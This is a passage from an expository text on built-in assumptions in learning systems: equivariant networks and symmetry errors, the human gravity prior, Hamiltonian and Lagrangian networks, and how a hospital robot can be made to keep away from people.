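Engineers often build in the other two assumptions together by using a convolutional network, but we can count how many weights each one removes. If a network layer turns a greyscale image of 100 × 100 pixels into another of the same size, and every output pixel depends on every input pixel, the layer has 10^4 × 10^4 = 100 million weights. Assuming that only nearby pixels matter lets engineers connect each output pixel to a patch of 3 × 3 input pixels, which leaves about 90,000 weights. If they also assume that no position is special, they can use the same nine weights for every patch.

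A fully connected network contains neither assumption. It has no information about which pixels are neighbours, so it would learn just as well if somebody shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, whereas a convolutional network would lose its advantage.

Both assumptions have exceptions in a hospital. The floors of a corridor and an operating theatre may be only ten centimetres apart, separated by a thin wall, but a wet floor in the corridor doesn't make the theatre floor wet. A parked trolley looks the same everywhere, but the robot is allowed to leave it in an alcove and not in front of a fire door. A network that outputs only "trolley", regardless of position, has discarded the information the robot needs to distinguish these two cases.

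### Invariance and equivariance

Let x be an input, such as a camera image, and let g be a transformation, such as a quarter turn. A function f is invariant if

f(gx) = f(x)

for every x and every g in the chosen set of transformations. It is equivariant if

f(gx) = g f(x).

In the second formula, g may stand for a different operation on each side. On the left it moves the pixels of an image, and on the right it might rotate an arrow that shows where to reach.

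Suppose the robot is at the point (0, 0) and sees a cup at (2, 1). A quarter turn to the left moves any point (a, b) to (−b, a), so the cup moves to (−1, 2). The distance to the cup is √5 metres before and after the turn, so distance is invariant. The point the robot should reach for moves in the same way as the cup, so that point is equivariant.

An engineer can make any network equivariant to quarter turns by running it on all four turned copies of the image, turning each answer back and averaging the four. If the image arrives already turned, the same four copies go through the network in a different order, and the average turns with the image. But this takes four times as much computation. The usual method is to tie weights together. Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, give the condition that the weights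 K of a layer must meet:

K(gy) = ρ_out(g) K(y) ρ_in(g)^(−1).

Here y is a position within the patch, and ρ_in(g) and ρ_out(g) describe what g does to the values entering and leaving the layer. In the simplest case, the values are brightnesses, which a turn moves without changing, and the condition becomes K(gy) = K(y). In a 3 × 3 patch, the four corners must then share one weight, the four edge pixels share another, and the centre has its own, so the patch needs three weights instead of nine.

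Such a layer cannot distinguish a horizontal line from a vertical one. Engineers therefore often apply a single set of nine weights in four orientations and keep all four results. When the image is rotated, the four results rotate too and change order, so the network retains information about direction. If every layer is equivariant, so is the whole network, because each layer's output rotates with its input. For an invariant output, such as the name of an object, the last layer can take the average or the largest value over all positions and orientations.

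The choice of transformations is itself an assumption. If everyone in a corridor keeps to the right, rotating the scene by half a turn preserves this rule, because people walking the other way also keep to their right. In a mirror image, everyone would keep to the left, so a robot with built-in mirror symmetry could not learn the rule. Similarly, north and east may be interchangeable in a ward, but up and down are not, because of gravity.

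### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic symmetry

The symmetry in a network may not match the task. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three cases and illustrates them with a digit-reading network that is invariant to half turns. In the table, p(gx) is the probability density of the transformed input and f is the true answer.

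| Digit | After a half turn | Condition | Equivariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | still a 0 | p(gx) > 0 and f(gx) = g f(x) | correct |
| 6 | a 9 | p(gx) > 0 and f(gx) ≠ g f(x) | incorrect |
| 4 | an upside-down 4, which never occurs in the data | p(gx) = 0 | extrinsic |

Each label applies to a digit and a transformation together, so one task can contain all three cases in different proportions. For example, a handwritten 4 can look like a 7 after a quarter turn and then a flip, so the symmetry is incorrect for that combination.

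Incorrect symmetry puts a ceiling on accuracy, which one can calculate before training anything. Group together all the inputs that the transformations turn into one another. An invariant classifier has to give every member of a group the same label. The best it can do is to choose the label that is most common in the group, and it will be wrong about all the other members. Its total error is therefore at least

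Σ (P(group) − P(most common label in the group)),

where the sum runs over all groups and the second term is the probability of the group's members that have this label.

Suppose 6s and 9s each make up 10 per cent of the data, and every 6 has an equally common 9 as its half turn. A classifier that must give both digits in a pair the same label can get only one of them right, so its accuracy cannot exceed 90 per cent. If each 9 were only two thirds as common as its matching 6, with 12 per cent 6s and 8 per cent 9s, the maximum would be 92 per cent. More training data would not raise it, because the symmetry is a hard assumption.

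When the answers are numbers, the constant answer that minimises mean squared error for a group is the average of the correct answers, and the remaining error is the variance within the group. A network that had to output the digit as a number, and give the same answer for 6 and 9, would do best to answer 7.5. It would always be wrong, with a squared error of 2.25.

Wang and colleagues tested the theoretical accuracy limit of 90 per cent on printed digits, using a network invariant to quarter turns and mirror images. It reached 92.5 per cent, while an ordinary convolutional network reached 96.6. The team suspects that the invariant network exceeded the limit because in some fonts a turned 9 is not quite a 6. The network could then tell them apart, and the calculation would not strictly apply. Almost all of the lost accuracy was still on 6s and 9s, as the theory predicts. The invariant network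 read 63 per cent of the 6s and 76 per cent of the 9s correctly, and at least 93 per cent of every other digit. With handwritten digits it did better on 6s and 9s, but it read only 92 per cent of the 2s correctly, against 99 for the ordinary network, because a flipped 2 can resemble a 5.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues found the same ceiling in a simulated robot arm trained to imitate demonstrations of two tasks. Its network had built-in mirror symmetry, so flipping the scene from left to right also flipped its action. This is correct for the first task, stacking a triangle on a cube. In the second task, sorting, the robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, so in the mirrored scene the network would push them the wrong way. If a fraction c of the tasks is stacking, the network can succeed in all of those and at best half of the others, so its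 success rate is at most 0.5 + 0.5c. The measured success rates closely followed this limit as the mixture changed, while an ordinary network did about equally well whatever the mixture.

### Why an inexact symmetry can still help

Exact symmetry is rare in practice. Turning the objects on a table has the same effect as turning the picture if the camera looks straight down, but not if it looks from the side. Turning a side view produces a picture of a tilted table, which the robot will never see. The 2022 experiments suggest that an equivariant network can still be suitable with a side view.

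Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train simulated robot arms on five tasks: pulling, pushing and picking up blocks, opening a drawer and putting a block in a bowl. The camera was set at an angle to the scene. The team used a standard method with two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward an action will bring. They made the actor equivariant and the critic invariant to quarter turns and mirror images. This version outperformed all four alternatives on every task, though each alternative had about as many weights and started from the same expert demonstrations. In seven further control tasks, such as balancing a pole, a symmetric version of another leading method always learned faster than the original, even though the floor pattern and background stars broke the symmetry.

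In a simpler test, the network received two pictures of three coloured ducks and had to predict how far the ducks had turned between them, in multiples of 45 degrees. The team disturbed the symmetry in seven ways. In six of them, the turned pictures never occurred in the data, so the symmetry was extrinsic. The equivariant network did better than the ordinary one in all six, especially with few training examples. An ordinary network did nearly as well when it was trained on turned copies of the pictures, even though the test pictures were not turned. This supports the team's explanation that training on pictures that never occur in the data helps a network learn the real symmetry of the objects.

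The seventh disturbance made the symmetry incorrect. The right answer changed sign (for example, from 45 degrees right to 45 degrees left) whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one, which depends on how the whole scene is turned. Changing the sign makes no difference for two of the eight angles, 0 and 180 degrees. For the other six, the network could be right only half the time, so its highest possible accuracy was 2/8 + 6/8 × 1/2 = 62.5 per cent. After training, it reached about this accuracy, which was lower than the ordinary network's.

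The advantage is also limited when the symmetry is extrinsic. As the team lowered the camera from directly overhead to 15 degrees above the table, the equivariant robots did worse, with the steepest drop below 30 degrees. Most ordinary robots were hardly affected, and they improved at pulling and pushing, perhaps because a view from the side shows the height of the gripper. In another variation, the program randomly flipped the camera picture at every step while the right action stayed the same. This made the symmetry incorrect, because flipped pictures now occurred in the data without a matching flip in the action. The equivariant robots barely learned, while the ordinary ones still learned a useful strategy.

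The 2023 work shows that even an extrinsic symmetry can seriously harm performance. Wang and colleagues repeated the sorting task but coloured the two sides of the workspace using a ten-step scale of greys, with an odd-numbered shade on the left and an even-numbered one on the right. The mirrored scenes therefore never occurred, so the error bound no longer limited accuracy. But the network with mirror symmetry could tell left from right only by learning which shades belonged to which side. It succeeded 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.5 per cent for the ordinary network, which could use left and right directly.

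For example, suppose two cups hang from the ceiling at opposite corners of a square, and two plates lie on the floor below the other two corners. A horizontal plane at mid-height separates the cups from the plates. But a learner that can use only flat boundaries, and must give any point and its mirror image across that plane the same label, cannot use height. Seen from above, the cups are at two opposite corners of a square and the plates are at the other two, so no straight line separates them. The learner can therefore get at most three of the four right, even though there are no objects at the mirrored positions.

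The cases differ in whether the inexact symmetry approximates a true one. Turning an image taken at a slant is roughly like turning the objects, which is a true symmetry of picking up a block. Sorting has no true mirror symmetry, and the constraint hides the feature that matters most. Wang and colleagues leave open exactly when an extrinsic symmetry helps, so this comparison is only a rule of thumb. All of these robot results come from simulations.

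Equivariant networks were first useful in tasks where the symmetry is known and correct, and researchers are still improving them for such tasks. In *Representation Learning for Equivariant Inference with Guarantees*, Ordoñez-Apraez, Kostić and colleagues (2026) used the symmetry of a four-legged robot's body to predict its momentum from noisy measurements of its joints. Their method matched or outperformed earlier symmetric networks in such predictions, and they proved bounds on how its error falls as the number of examples grows.

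### Confidence under the wrong symmetry

A robot that makes mistakes can still be safe if it can predict when it is likely to make them. A classifier is well calibrated if it is right 80 per cent of the time when it reports 80 per cent confidence, and likewise for every other level. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

The digit reader might be always right, and fully confident, about every digit except 6 and 9, which it gets right half the time. If it reports 95 per cent confidence on those two digits, which make up a fifth of the data, the gap between confidence and accuracy on them is 45 percentage points, and the overall calibration error is 9 points. If it reports 50 per cent confidence on them, the calibration error is zero. An incorrect symmetry therefore limits accuracy, but whether the network becomes overconfident depends on training.

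In *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions*, Berman, Ginesin and colleagues (2025) proved upper and lower bounds on the calibration error, but these can be very loose. In one example with two labels, where the symmetry forces an error of at least 30 per cent, the bounds allow any calibration error up to 70 per cent. The team also ran experiments. In one, the data were points along spirals at different heights, and the network had to ignore height even though the right label for some points depended on it. When such points made up most of the data, the network was right less than about 70 per cent of the time and its calibration error reached 25 per cent. The team designed this dataset to show that the effect is possible, and does not expect it in every case.

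Building in a correct symmetry did not reliably improve calibration. When Berman and colleagues classified images of galaxies, which have no preferred orientation, networks with more built-in rotations were generally more accurate, but their calibration error showed no clear trend. Ordoñez-Apraez and colleagues report that, when the four-legged robot ran over rough terrain after a strong initial disturbance, only their method gave well-calibrated ranges for its energy during both the disturbance and the recovery. However, they designed the method to estimate the whole distribution of possible outcomes, so the symmetry may not fully explain the result.

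Besides being overconfident, a network can report its own errors as noise in the data. In another experiment, Berman and colleagues had a network predict an arrow at each point of a plane and estimate how noisy the data were. The data had no noise, and each arrow was the point's position vector turned by 90 degrees. But the network could not fit the arrows because its built-in symmetry was incorrect for this pattern. It predicted arrows of almost zero length and reported a very high level of noise.

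This could be worse for the hospital robot than an ordinary mistake, because engineers often want a robot to gather more data where its knowledge is poor and to accept errors where the world is unpredictable. If the robot with mirror symmetry keeps meeting people on the wrong side of the corridor and treats these errors as random, nothing will prompt it to gather more data, and its engineers may not suspect the symmetry.

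## Gravity as a built-in assumption

Because of gravity, up differs from down, so a robot that treats all directions alike still needs an assumption about falling. The assumption that things fall has three parts: unsupported objects start to move, they move in a particular direction, and they gain speed at a constant rate. On Earth this rate, called g, is about 9.8 metres per second for every second of falling.

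Each part of the assumption can be wrong while the others are right. A helium balloon rises because the air pushes it up harder than gravity pulls it down. A cup dropped inside an ambulance that is braking sharply drifts towards the driver as it falls. Air resistance soon stops a falling sheet of paper from gaining speed. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong as on Earth, a cup falls straight down but takes 1.1 seconds to cover one metre instead of 0.45. To adjust to the Moon, a robot only has to correct its value for the strength of gravity.

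People rely on the same assumption, and experimenters have tested how readily they give it up.

### Why catching a ball requires a value of g

About 150 to 200 milliseconds pass between a change in what a person sees and the movement of the hand in response, according to Lacquaniti, Bosco and colleagues (2013), in *Visual gravitational motion and the vestibular system in humans*. A catcher therefore has to predict. If a ball is at height x and moves upwards at speed v, its height after a further time Δt is

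x + vΔt − ½g(Δt)².

Over 0.2 seconds the last term comes to 20 centimetres, so a catcher who ignored gravity would hold their hand 20 centimetres too high. The catcher also cannot simply observe the acceleration, because human vision is poor at estimating accelerations and the same fall produces a smaller acceleration in the eye when the ball is further away.

A built-in value of g also helps an observer judge a ball's speed. If someone throws a ball at an observer's face at a horizontal speed of 6 metres per second, the tangent of its angle above eye level after t seconds is gt/(2 × 6). A ball thrown at 7.8 metres per second, in gravity 1.3 times as strong, appears at the same angle at every moment, so the observer needs to know g to work out the speed from the angle. In a simulation of 1,000 throws, Jörges and López-Moliner (2017), in *Gravity as a Strong Prior*, found that assuming the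 correct value of g greatly increased the share of correct speed estimates, though they concede that this result is rather trivial.

### Two weeks in orbit

In a 2001 study, Joseph McIntyre and colleagues had astronauts on a space shuttle catch a ball that moved down towards the hand at a constant speed of 0.7, 1.7 or 2.7 metres per second. According to Jörges and López-Moliner, on the third day of the mission the astronauts began to move too early and then partly reversed the movement, perhaps because they saw that the ball was late. On the ninth and fifteenth days they moved more smoothly but still started too early.

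This can happen even when an astronaut judges the ball's position and speed v correctly. Suppose the astronaut starts to move when the ball seems τ seconds away, but assumes that it is accelerating at g, as it would under Earth's gravity. The ball is then still vτ + ½gτ² away when the movement starts. At constant speed, it needs τ + gτ²/(2v) seconds to cover this distance, so the movement starts gτ²/(2v) seconds too early. With τ = 0.2 seconds, this is 0.07 seconds for the fastest ball and 0.28 seconds for the slowest.

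Lacquaniti and colleagues argue that such errors are hard to explain without a built-in g. People judge constant speeds well and are good at intercepting balls that move horizontally. If they relied on vision alone, practice should make them just as good with balls that move down at a constant speed.

Other researchers believe that catchers rely on current visual information and hardly predict. A baseball player could reach a high ball by running so that its angle above eye level keeps increasing at a steady rate. Aguado and López-Moliner (2021), in *Gravity and Known Size Calibrate Visual Information to Time Parabolic Trajectories*, defend the view that catchers predict, partly because people can hit a ball they have seen only briefly. But they also cite a simulation in which the two strategies led to indistinguishable behaviour as long as the player watched the ball throughout. Any predictions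 people do make are not based on a complete model of physics. Even expert baseball players placed the highest point of a four-second flight about 1.7 seconds too late.

The astronauts' timing was also not clearly inflexible in the sense defined earlier, which requires that the behaviour no longer works. McIntyre and colleagues designed the task so that the astronauts caught every ball, and the astronauts did not practise between the tests. They therefore had much less reason to change than the robot whose cups keep floating away from its tray.

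### Direction is easier to change than strength

The astronauts expected a ball from the shuttle's ceiling to speed up on its way to the floor. There was no physical "down" in orbit, so they must have inferred one from the look of the cabin or the position of their bodies.

An aeroplane on a curved path can also make its passengers weightless for about 20 seconds, after a climb in which they feel 1.5 to 1.8 times their normal weight. Senot and colleagues asked people on such flights to intercept balls in virtual reality. In the weightless phase, their timing errors reversed, as if they expected gravity to pull towards the ceiling. Lacquaniti and colleagues attribute the reversal to the otoliths, organs of the inner ear that respond to acceleration. When the extra weight suddenly disappears, the otoliths produce the same signal as an upward pull would.

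The expected direction of gravity reversed within seconds, whereas the expected acceleration was still present after two weeks in orbit. These findings came from different tasks, but experiments on the ground also suggest that people work out the direction each time from several cues. Moscatelli and Lacquaniti asked people to judge how long a target moved. The researchers attributed 43 per cent of the effect of direction to the scenery in the picture, 37 per cent to the observer's posture and 20 per cent to the target's direction relative to the true vertical.

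### Gravity as a strong prior

Jörges and López-Moliner explain the slow adaptation with Bayes' rule. The brain combines a prior for g with sensory evidence and gives more weight to whichever is more precise. They call the gravity prior "strong" because a lifetime on Earth has made it so precise that it outweighs almost any contrary evidence.

Suppose the prior for g is centred on 9.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the value in Jörges and López-Moliner's simulation, and a glance at a floating ball gives an estimate of 0 with a standard deviation of 5. Each weight is one divided by the squared standard deviation, so the prior has a weight of 4 and the glance 0.04. The new estimate is 9.8 × 4/4.04, or about 9.7. It would take 100 such glances to bring the estimate down to 4.9, but only one if the glance were as precise as the prior. A person may therefore adapt slowly because the evidence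 is imprecise as well as because the prior is strong. Jörges and López-Moliner note that people can partly revise another strong prior, that light comes from above, and suggest that this is easier because the eye readily detects where light comes from.

However, an astronaut sees far more than 100 floating objects in two weeks. Either the prior is much more precise than 0.5, or astronauts do not apply what they see in other situations to catching. Jörges and López-Moliner found no measurements of the prior's precision. Until someone measures it independently, calling the prior "strong" adds little to the observation that astronauts adapt slowly.

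### Partial adaptation within a few trials

Myrka Zago and colleagues tested adaptation on Earth. Participants watched a ball descend on a screen while a real ball dropped behind it, and had to punch the real ball as it reached the screen's lower edge. When the ball on the screen moved at a constant speed, as it would in weightlessness, people punched too early. They improved for five or six trials, then levelled off without becoming as good as they were with normally accelerating balls.

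The participants' timing with normal balls stayed the same throughout, so they had apparently not changed their value of g. According to the analysis Jörges and López-Moliner report, the participants may have learned to wait until the last possible moment, about 0.12 seconds before contact. In the formula above, reducing τ from 0.2 to 0.123 cuts the error for the slowest ball from 0.28 to 0.11 seconds. People can thus change their behaviour considerably without revising the assumption behind it.

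Baurès and colleagues object that the set-up may have prevented full adaptation. The real ball was still accelerating, so it moved faster than the ball on the screen. At the lowest speed, participants had 24 milliseconds to hit it, although they would have expected 214 from the ball on the screen. Zago and colleagues replied that this mismatch almost disappeared at the highest speed, where participants still punched too early. Jörges and López-Moliner accept that the mismatch could explain part of the remaining error.

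In a more recent experiment, people adapted to weaker gravity quickly. In *Realizing the gravity of the simulation*, Rock, Kwak and colleagues (2024) put 20 people in climbing harnesses with springs that supported about half their weight. The participants jumped to a target height ten times at normal weight, 50 times with the springs, and ten more times without them. They missed the target by an average of 1.3 centimetres at first and by much more when the springs took effect. By the last jump with the springs, they were about as accurate as at the start.

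Back at normal weight, they jumped too low. They also tensed most of their calf muscles too late before landing, as if they expected a slower fall. A fall from the average height of this jump takes 236 milliseconds in normal gravity and 331 in the simulated weaker gravity. If they had fully expected the weaker gravity, they would have tensed their muscles 95 milliseconds late. The delay in one calf muscle was about 26 milliseconds. Rock and colleagues interpret this as a sign that sensations during the jump had already corrected most of the expectation. The jumps were back to normal by the tenth attempt, although some muscles still tensed less than before.

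These people adapted within 50 jumps, while astronauts kept their old timing for two weeks. Rock and colleagues suggest an explanation: jumping at half weight is similar enough to ordinary jumping for the brain to adjust its existing expectation. Weightless astronauts have to learn an entirely new way of moving, which may leave their expectations about catching untouched. The jumpers may instead have learned only how hard to push with their legs, and nothing about gravity in general. Nobody asked them to catch a ball afterwards, so the experiment can't rule this out. Rock and colleagues leave open whether the adaptation carries over to other tasks.

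### Toddlers and the bent tube

The psychologist Bruce Hood described a related error in young children in 1995. He dropped a ball into one of several opaque, bent tubes that led to different boxes below. Toddlers tended to look in the box directly under where he had dropped the ball, even though the tube led to another, and they often repeated the mistake.

The children may have a strong prior that objects fall straight down, or they may know that the tube guides the ball but be unable to suppress a habit of looking underneath. Hood later found fewer such errors when the ball appeared to travel up the tubes. This makes a general preference for straight lines unlikely, but a habit that children acquired by watching things fall would produce the same pattern. In another experiment, children did better when an adult told them to imagine the ball rolling through the tube, which suggests that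 some of them had the necessary knowledge but failed to use it.

A robot can have the same two faults. If its model of tubes is wrong, it needs more data. If the model is right but a fast routine sends the gripper downwards before the model has produced an answer, more data about tubes won't help.

### How to build mechanics into a network

The robots discussed so far had a built-in assumption about falling. Engineers can instead build in the general laws of mechanics and let the system learn the strength of gravity from data. The best-known examples are Hamiltonian and Lagrangian neural networks, named after two mathematicians who restated Newton's laws in terms of energy.

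Take a pendulum with a weight of 1 kilogram on a rod 1 metre long. Let q be its angle from the vertical and p its momentum, which for this pendulum has the same numerical value as the speed at which the angle changes. Its energy, also called the Hamiltonian, is

H(q, p) = p²/2 + 9.8(1 − cos q).

The first term is the energy of motion and the second the energy of height. Two rules turn this function into a forecast:

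dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

Here ∂H/∂p is the rate at which H changes when only p changes, and ∂H/∂q is the rate when only q changes. For the pendulum, the rules give dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −9.8 sin q. The second equation describes gravity pulling the weight back towards the lowest point.

An ordinary network would learn to output dq/dt and dp/dt directly. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, instead had a network learn H itself, in four steps:

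1. The network receives q and p and outputs a single number.
2. The program calculates how this number changes with q and with p.
3. The two rules turn these rates of change into a forecast of the motion.
4. Training adjusts the weights until the forecast matches the observed motion.

The advantage is that the forecast always conserves the learned energy H. Along the predicted path, H changes at the rate (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q), which is zero whatever the weights are.

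Suppose an ordinary network learns dp/dt = −9.8 sin q + 0.01p, where the last term is a small error. For small swings, the pendulum's energy then grows by about 1 per cent a second and is 2.7 times too large after 100 seconds. A Hamiltonian network that receives the true momentum cannot make this error. But friction has the same form with the opposite sign, for example −0.01p, so the network cannot represent friction either. Energy conservation is a hard assumption here, but the value of g is not built in. The same network could therefore learn the motion of a pendulum on the Moon, but it could not learn that a real pendulum eventually stops, however much data it received.

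The results reflect both effects. On a simulated pendulum without friction, Greydanus and colleagues found that both kinds of network predicted the rates of change with almost the same error, but the Hamiltonian network had a smaller energy error (0.025 against 0.042). On a single recording of a real pendulum with a little friction, the Hamiltonian network's error in the rates was nearly three times as large as the ordinary network's (0.0060 against 0.0022). Its energy error was still much smaller (0.014 against 0.39), because the ordinary network's energy drifted from the true value by more than the real pendulum lost to friction.

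### The Lagrangian version

Momentum is hard to measure in many systems. In a double pendulum, where a second pendulum hangs from the first, each momentum depends on both speeds and on the angle between the rods. *Forecasting Hamiltonian dynamics without canonical coordinates* (2020) reports that a Hamiltonian network given speeds instead of momenta can do worse than an ordinary network.

A Lagrangian network needs only positions and speeds. It learns the energy of motion minus the energy of height, which for the single pendulum is L(q, v) = v²/2 − 9.8(1 − cos q), where v is the speed. *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) gives the general formula for the acceleration. With a single angle, it is

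acceleration = (∂L/∂q − v · ∂²L/∂q∂v) / (∂²L/∂v²).

For the pendulum, the first term is −9.8 sin q, the second is zero and the denominator is 1, so the result is again −9.8 sin q. The denominator measures how the slope of L changes with speed. A network that uses ReLU, the usual activation function, is made of straight pieces, so its denominator is zero and the formula fails. Cranmer, Greydanus and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Neural Networks*, tried several alternatives and chose a smooth one. On a double pendulum, their network predicted accelerations about as well as an ordinary network, but its energy error averaged 0.4 per cent of the maximum potential energy, compared with 8 per cent for the ordinary network.

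In *Deep Lagrangian Networks*, Lutter, Ritter and Peters (2019) had already used a more restricted version for robots. They reported that it learned faster than earlier methods and performed better on unfamiliar movements.

### Where the gains come from

In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested whether these successes came from energy conservation, which seemed the natural explanation. They did this by separating the assumptions that a Hamiltonian neural network combines.

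They first compared Hamiltonian and ordinary networks whose long-term predictions were equally accurate, and found that both violated the true conservation of energy to the same degree. A Hamiltonian network conserves the energy function it has learned, which can differ from the true one. Training matches only the function's slopes, and small errors in the slopes can add up to a large error in the energy.

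Next, the researchers gave ordinary networks an extra penalty for departing from the mathematical form of Hamiltonian motion. The penalty had no real benefit, and in some systems the networks that followed the form more closely made worse predictions.

The assumption that mattered most was a much simpler one, that position changes at a rate equal to speed. A network with this built in only has to learn acceleration. When Gruver and colleagues built it into ordinary networks, they closed most of the gap with the Hamiltonian network. The remaining gap appeared only in systems described by angles. For a double pendulum, the formula for the energy is much shorter than the one for the accelerations, so a network can learn it more easily. For weights on springs, described by ordinary coordinates, the two formulas are about equally complex, and the Hamiltonian network had no advantage.

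The simpler assumption also holds when there is friction, a motor or a collision with the floor, all of which change a system's energy. Gruver and colleagues trained networks on walking and hopping robots in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. The Hamiltonian networks did worse than ordinary ones on every robot and had trouble fitting even the training data. The networks that modelled acceleration directly did best, but on two other systems, a pendulum near magnets and a spinning rotor, the ordinary network did slightly better than they did.

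Another remedy is to keep the Hamiltonian and add a term for outside forces, so that the pendulum's second rule becomes dp/dt = −∂H/∂q − λp, where λ is the strength of the friction. The network can then learn that energy is lost, and if λ turns out to be zero, the model conserves energy as before. Gruver and colleagues found that a simpler network that learned only acceleration did nearly as well as a model of this type on pendulums with drag. Other researchers have added explicit models of contact.

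Recent work on these networks still uses systems without friction. *Velocity-Inferred Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025) showed that, on a simulated pendulum, a Hamiltonian network can estimate momentum from a series of positions and conserves energy far better than an ordinary network. *Learning Relativistic Geodesics and Chaotic Dynamics via Stabilized Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) deals with the difficulty of training Lagrangian networks, and its tests include a frictionless double pendulum. Training remains difficult enough that *Learned Lagrangian Models of PDEs via Euler-Lagrange Residual Minimization* (2026) uses a more restricted design for its own double pendulum, inspired by that of Lutter and colleagues, to keep training simple. These tests do not challenge Gruver and colleagues' finding about walking robots, whose feet hit the ground at every step.

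## Keeping away from people as a built-in rule

Keeping away from people is a rule about what to do, unlike the assumptions about space and gravity, so engineers have to judge it by how much harm it prevents and how much it hinders the robot's work. They may keep it even though the robot would deliver faster without it, but they would have no reason to keep an assumption about falling that made the robot's predictions worse.

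Suppose that passing within a metre of somebody saves the hospital robot 10 seconds over going around, and that one close pass in 100,000 injures someone. If the robot had 300 chances a day to pass closely and took them all, it would save 50 minutes a day but injure someone about every 11 months. Most hospitals would rather have a slower robot than accept those injuries.

The robot also could not reasonably learn the rule for itself. To be 95 per cent sure that it causes no more than one injury per 100,000 close passes, it would need about 300,000 passes without an injury, which would take 1,000 days. If the true rate is one in 100,000, it would injure three people on average over that many passes. Building in the rule avoids this harm, which is more serious than the broken cups avoided by a built-in assumption about gravity.

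The rule still has exceptions. A robot that helps patients put on a shirt has to touch them.

### Three ways to build it in

Engineers can put a penalty for closeness in the reward, but this doesn't guarantee that the robot will keep any particular distance from people. Suppose the robot loses one point for every second a delivery takes and another ten for every second it spends within a metre of a person. It would lose 20 extra points by squeezing past a nurse for two seconds and 30 by taking a detour that adds 30 seconds, so it will squeeze past. If the engineers double the penalty, the robot will take that detour, but it will still squeeze past if the detour adds 60 seconds.

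The robot also has to incur this penalty many times before it learns to avoid it, so early in training it will often come too close to people and collect data on how they behave at half a metre. A very high penalty can stop it from learning at all. Suppose an untrained robot completes one delivery in ten, earns 100 points for each, and loses 80 points per attempt because it spends eight seconds too close to somebody. An attempt then brings 10 − 80 = −70 points on average, while staying at the charging station brings zero. The robot may learn to stay there before it becomes good enough at deliveries to gain points from them.

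A fixed distance limit instead uses a safety filter to override any action that would take the robot within a metre of a person, from the first minute of training and however large the reward. Its guarantee depends on the detector and the brakes. At 1 metre per second, a robot that reacts after 0.2 seconds and then slows by 1 metre per second every second needs 0.7 metres and 1.2 seconds to stop. In that time, a person walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second covers 1.7 metres. To leave a metre between them, the robot must start reacting when the person is 3.4 metres away. The person can still walk up to the robot after it stops, so the filter guarantees only that the robot will not itself move within a metre of the person. The filter also leaves the robot with almost no data on what happens at close range.

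The remaining option is a penalty term that training cannot change. It suits a robot that plans by predicting what would happen on several possible routes, adding up the penalties for each and taking the route with the lowest total. The term applies from the first plan, because the robot does not have to experience a penalty before avoiding it. Suppose the penalty is one point per second of travel, plus 20 per second spent within a metre of a person. A short route takes 15 seconds, two of them close to a nurse, and so scores 55. The robot instead takes a 45-second detour, which scores 45. But if it wrongly predicts that the nurse will step back, it scores the short route at only 15 and drives towards her. Because training shapes the robot's predictions, engineers cannot guarantee that its behaviour will stay the same, even though they can guarantee that the formula will.

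### How avoidance can confirm itself

Suppose the engineers allow close passes and let the robot learn whether they save time overall. A close pass saves 10 seconds, but if it startles the person, the robot loses 100 seconds. The robot should therefore pass closely only if it expects to startle fewer than 10 per cent of people, and the true figure would be 2 per cent.

The engineers cautiously gave the robot the belief Beta(2, 8), as if it had already seen two bad passes and eight good ones. This puts its estimated chance of startling someone with a close pass at 20 per cent, so it goes around everyone. Because it never passes anyone closely, the estimate will still be 20 per cent a year later, and because every detour gets it to the ward, it records no failures. Each detour wastes 8 seconds on average, or 40 minutes a day if the robot meets 300 people. Eleven good close passes in a row would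 have lowered the estimate to 9.5 per cent and changed the robot's behaviour, and the chance of such a run is 80 per cent.

The robot corrects the opposite mistake through experience. Suppose it starts at Beta(1, 99), an estimate that it will startle 1 per cent of people, when the true figure is 30 per cent. It will pass people closely, and after about 45 passes, 13 or 14 of which startle someone, its estimate will rise above 10 per cent and it will stop passing so closely.

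Avoidance can become permanent even when the initial belief is reasonable. A robot that starts at Beta(1, 11) estimates that 8.3 per cent of close passes will cause trouble, so it tries them. But one bad pass among the first eight raises its estimate to 10 per cent or more, and from then on it goes around everyone. With a true rate of 2 per cent, this happens to about 15 robots in 100. The others may learn that close passes are nearly always harmless.

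A fixed distance limit also prevents the engineers from learning whether half a metre would have been enough, because their records contain no close passes. They could watch how people react to porters with trolleys, though people may react differently to a robot. Whether they should ever loosen a protective rule on such evidence is a separate question.

People can also keep avoiding something harmless. *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli* describes an experiment in which participants often gave up rewards they could have earned by approaching something they had learned to fear. The avoidance weakened over time, and high rewards reduced it, but it was still surprisingly strong after 324 trials without harm. Self-confirmation may explain some of this, since a person who stays away does not find out that the danger has gone. Recordings of the participants' mouse movements suggest another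 cause, because they show that information about the feared stimulus affected choices faster and more strongly than information about the reward did.

### Innate tendencies that compete with learning

Psychologists call this kind of influence a Pavlovian bias. As *The impact of social anxiety on feedback-based go and nogo learning* explains, people find it easier to learn to act for a reward than to hold back for one. But they find it easier to learn to avoid a punishment by holding back than by acting.

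Pigeons have a similar tendency. In 1968, Brown and Jenkins lit a small key whenever food was about to arrive. The birds began to peck the key, although the food came whether they pecked or not. A year later, Williams and Williams withheld the food whenever a bird pecked. The pigeons pecked less but did not stop, so they lost food.

Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, modelled this as a competition between what the pigeon has learned and an innate urge to approach signs of food. In their model, the probability that the pigeon holds back is

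p = σ(μ((1 − ω)(q_N − q_G) − ωv)).

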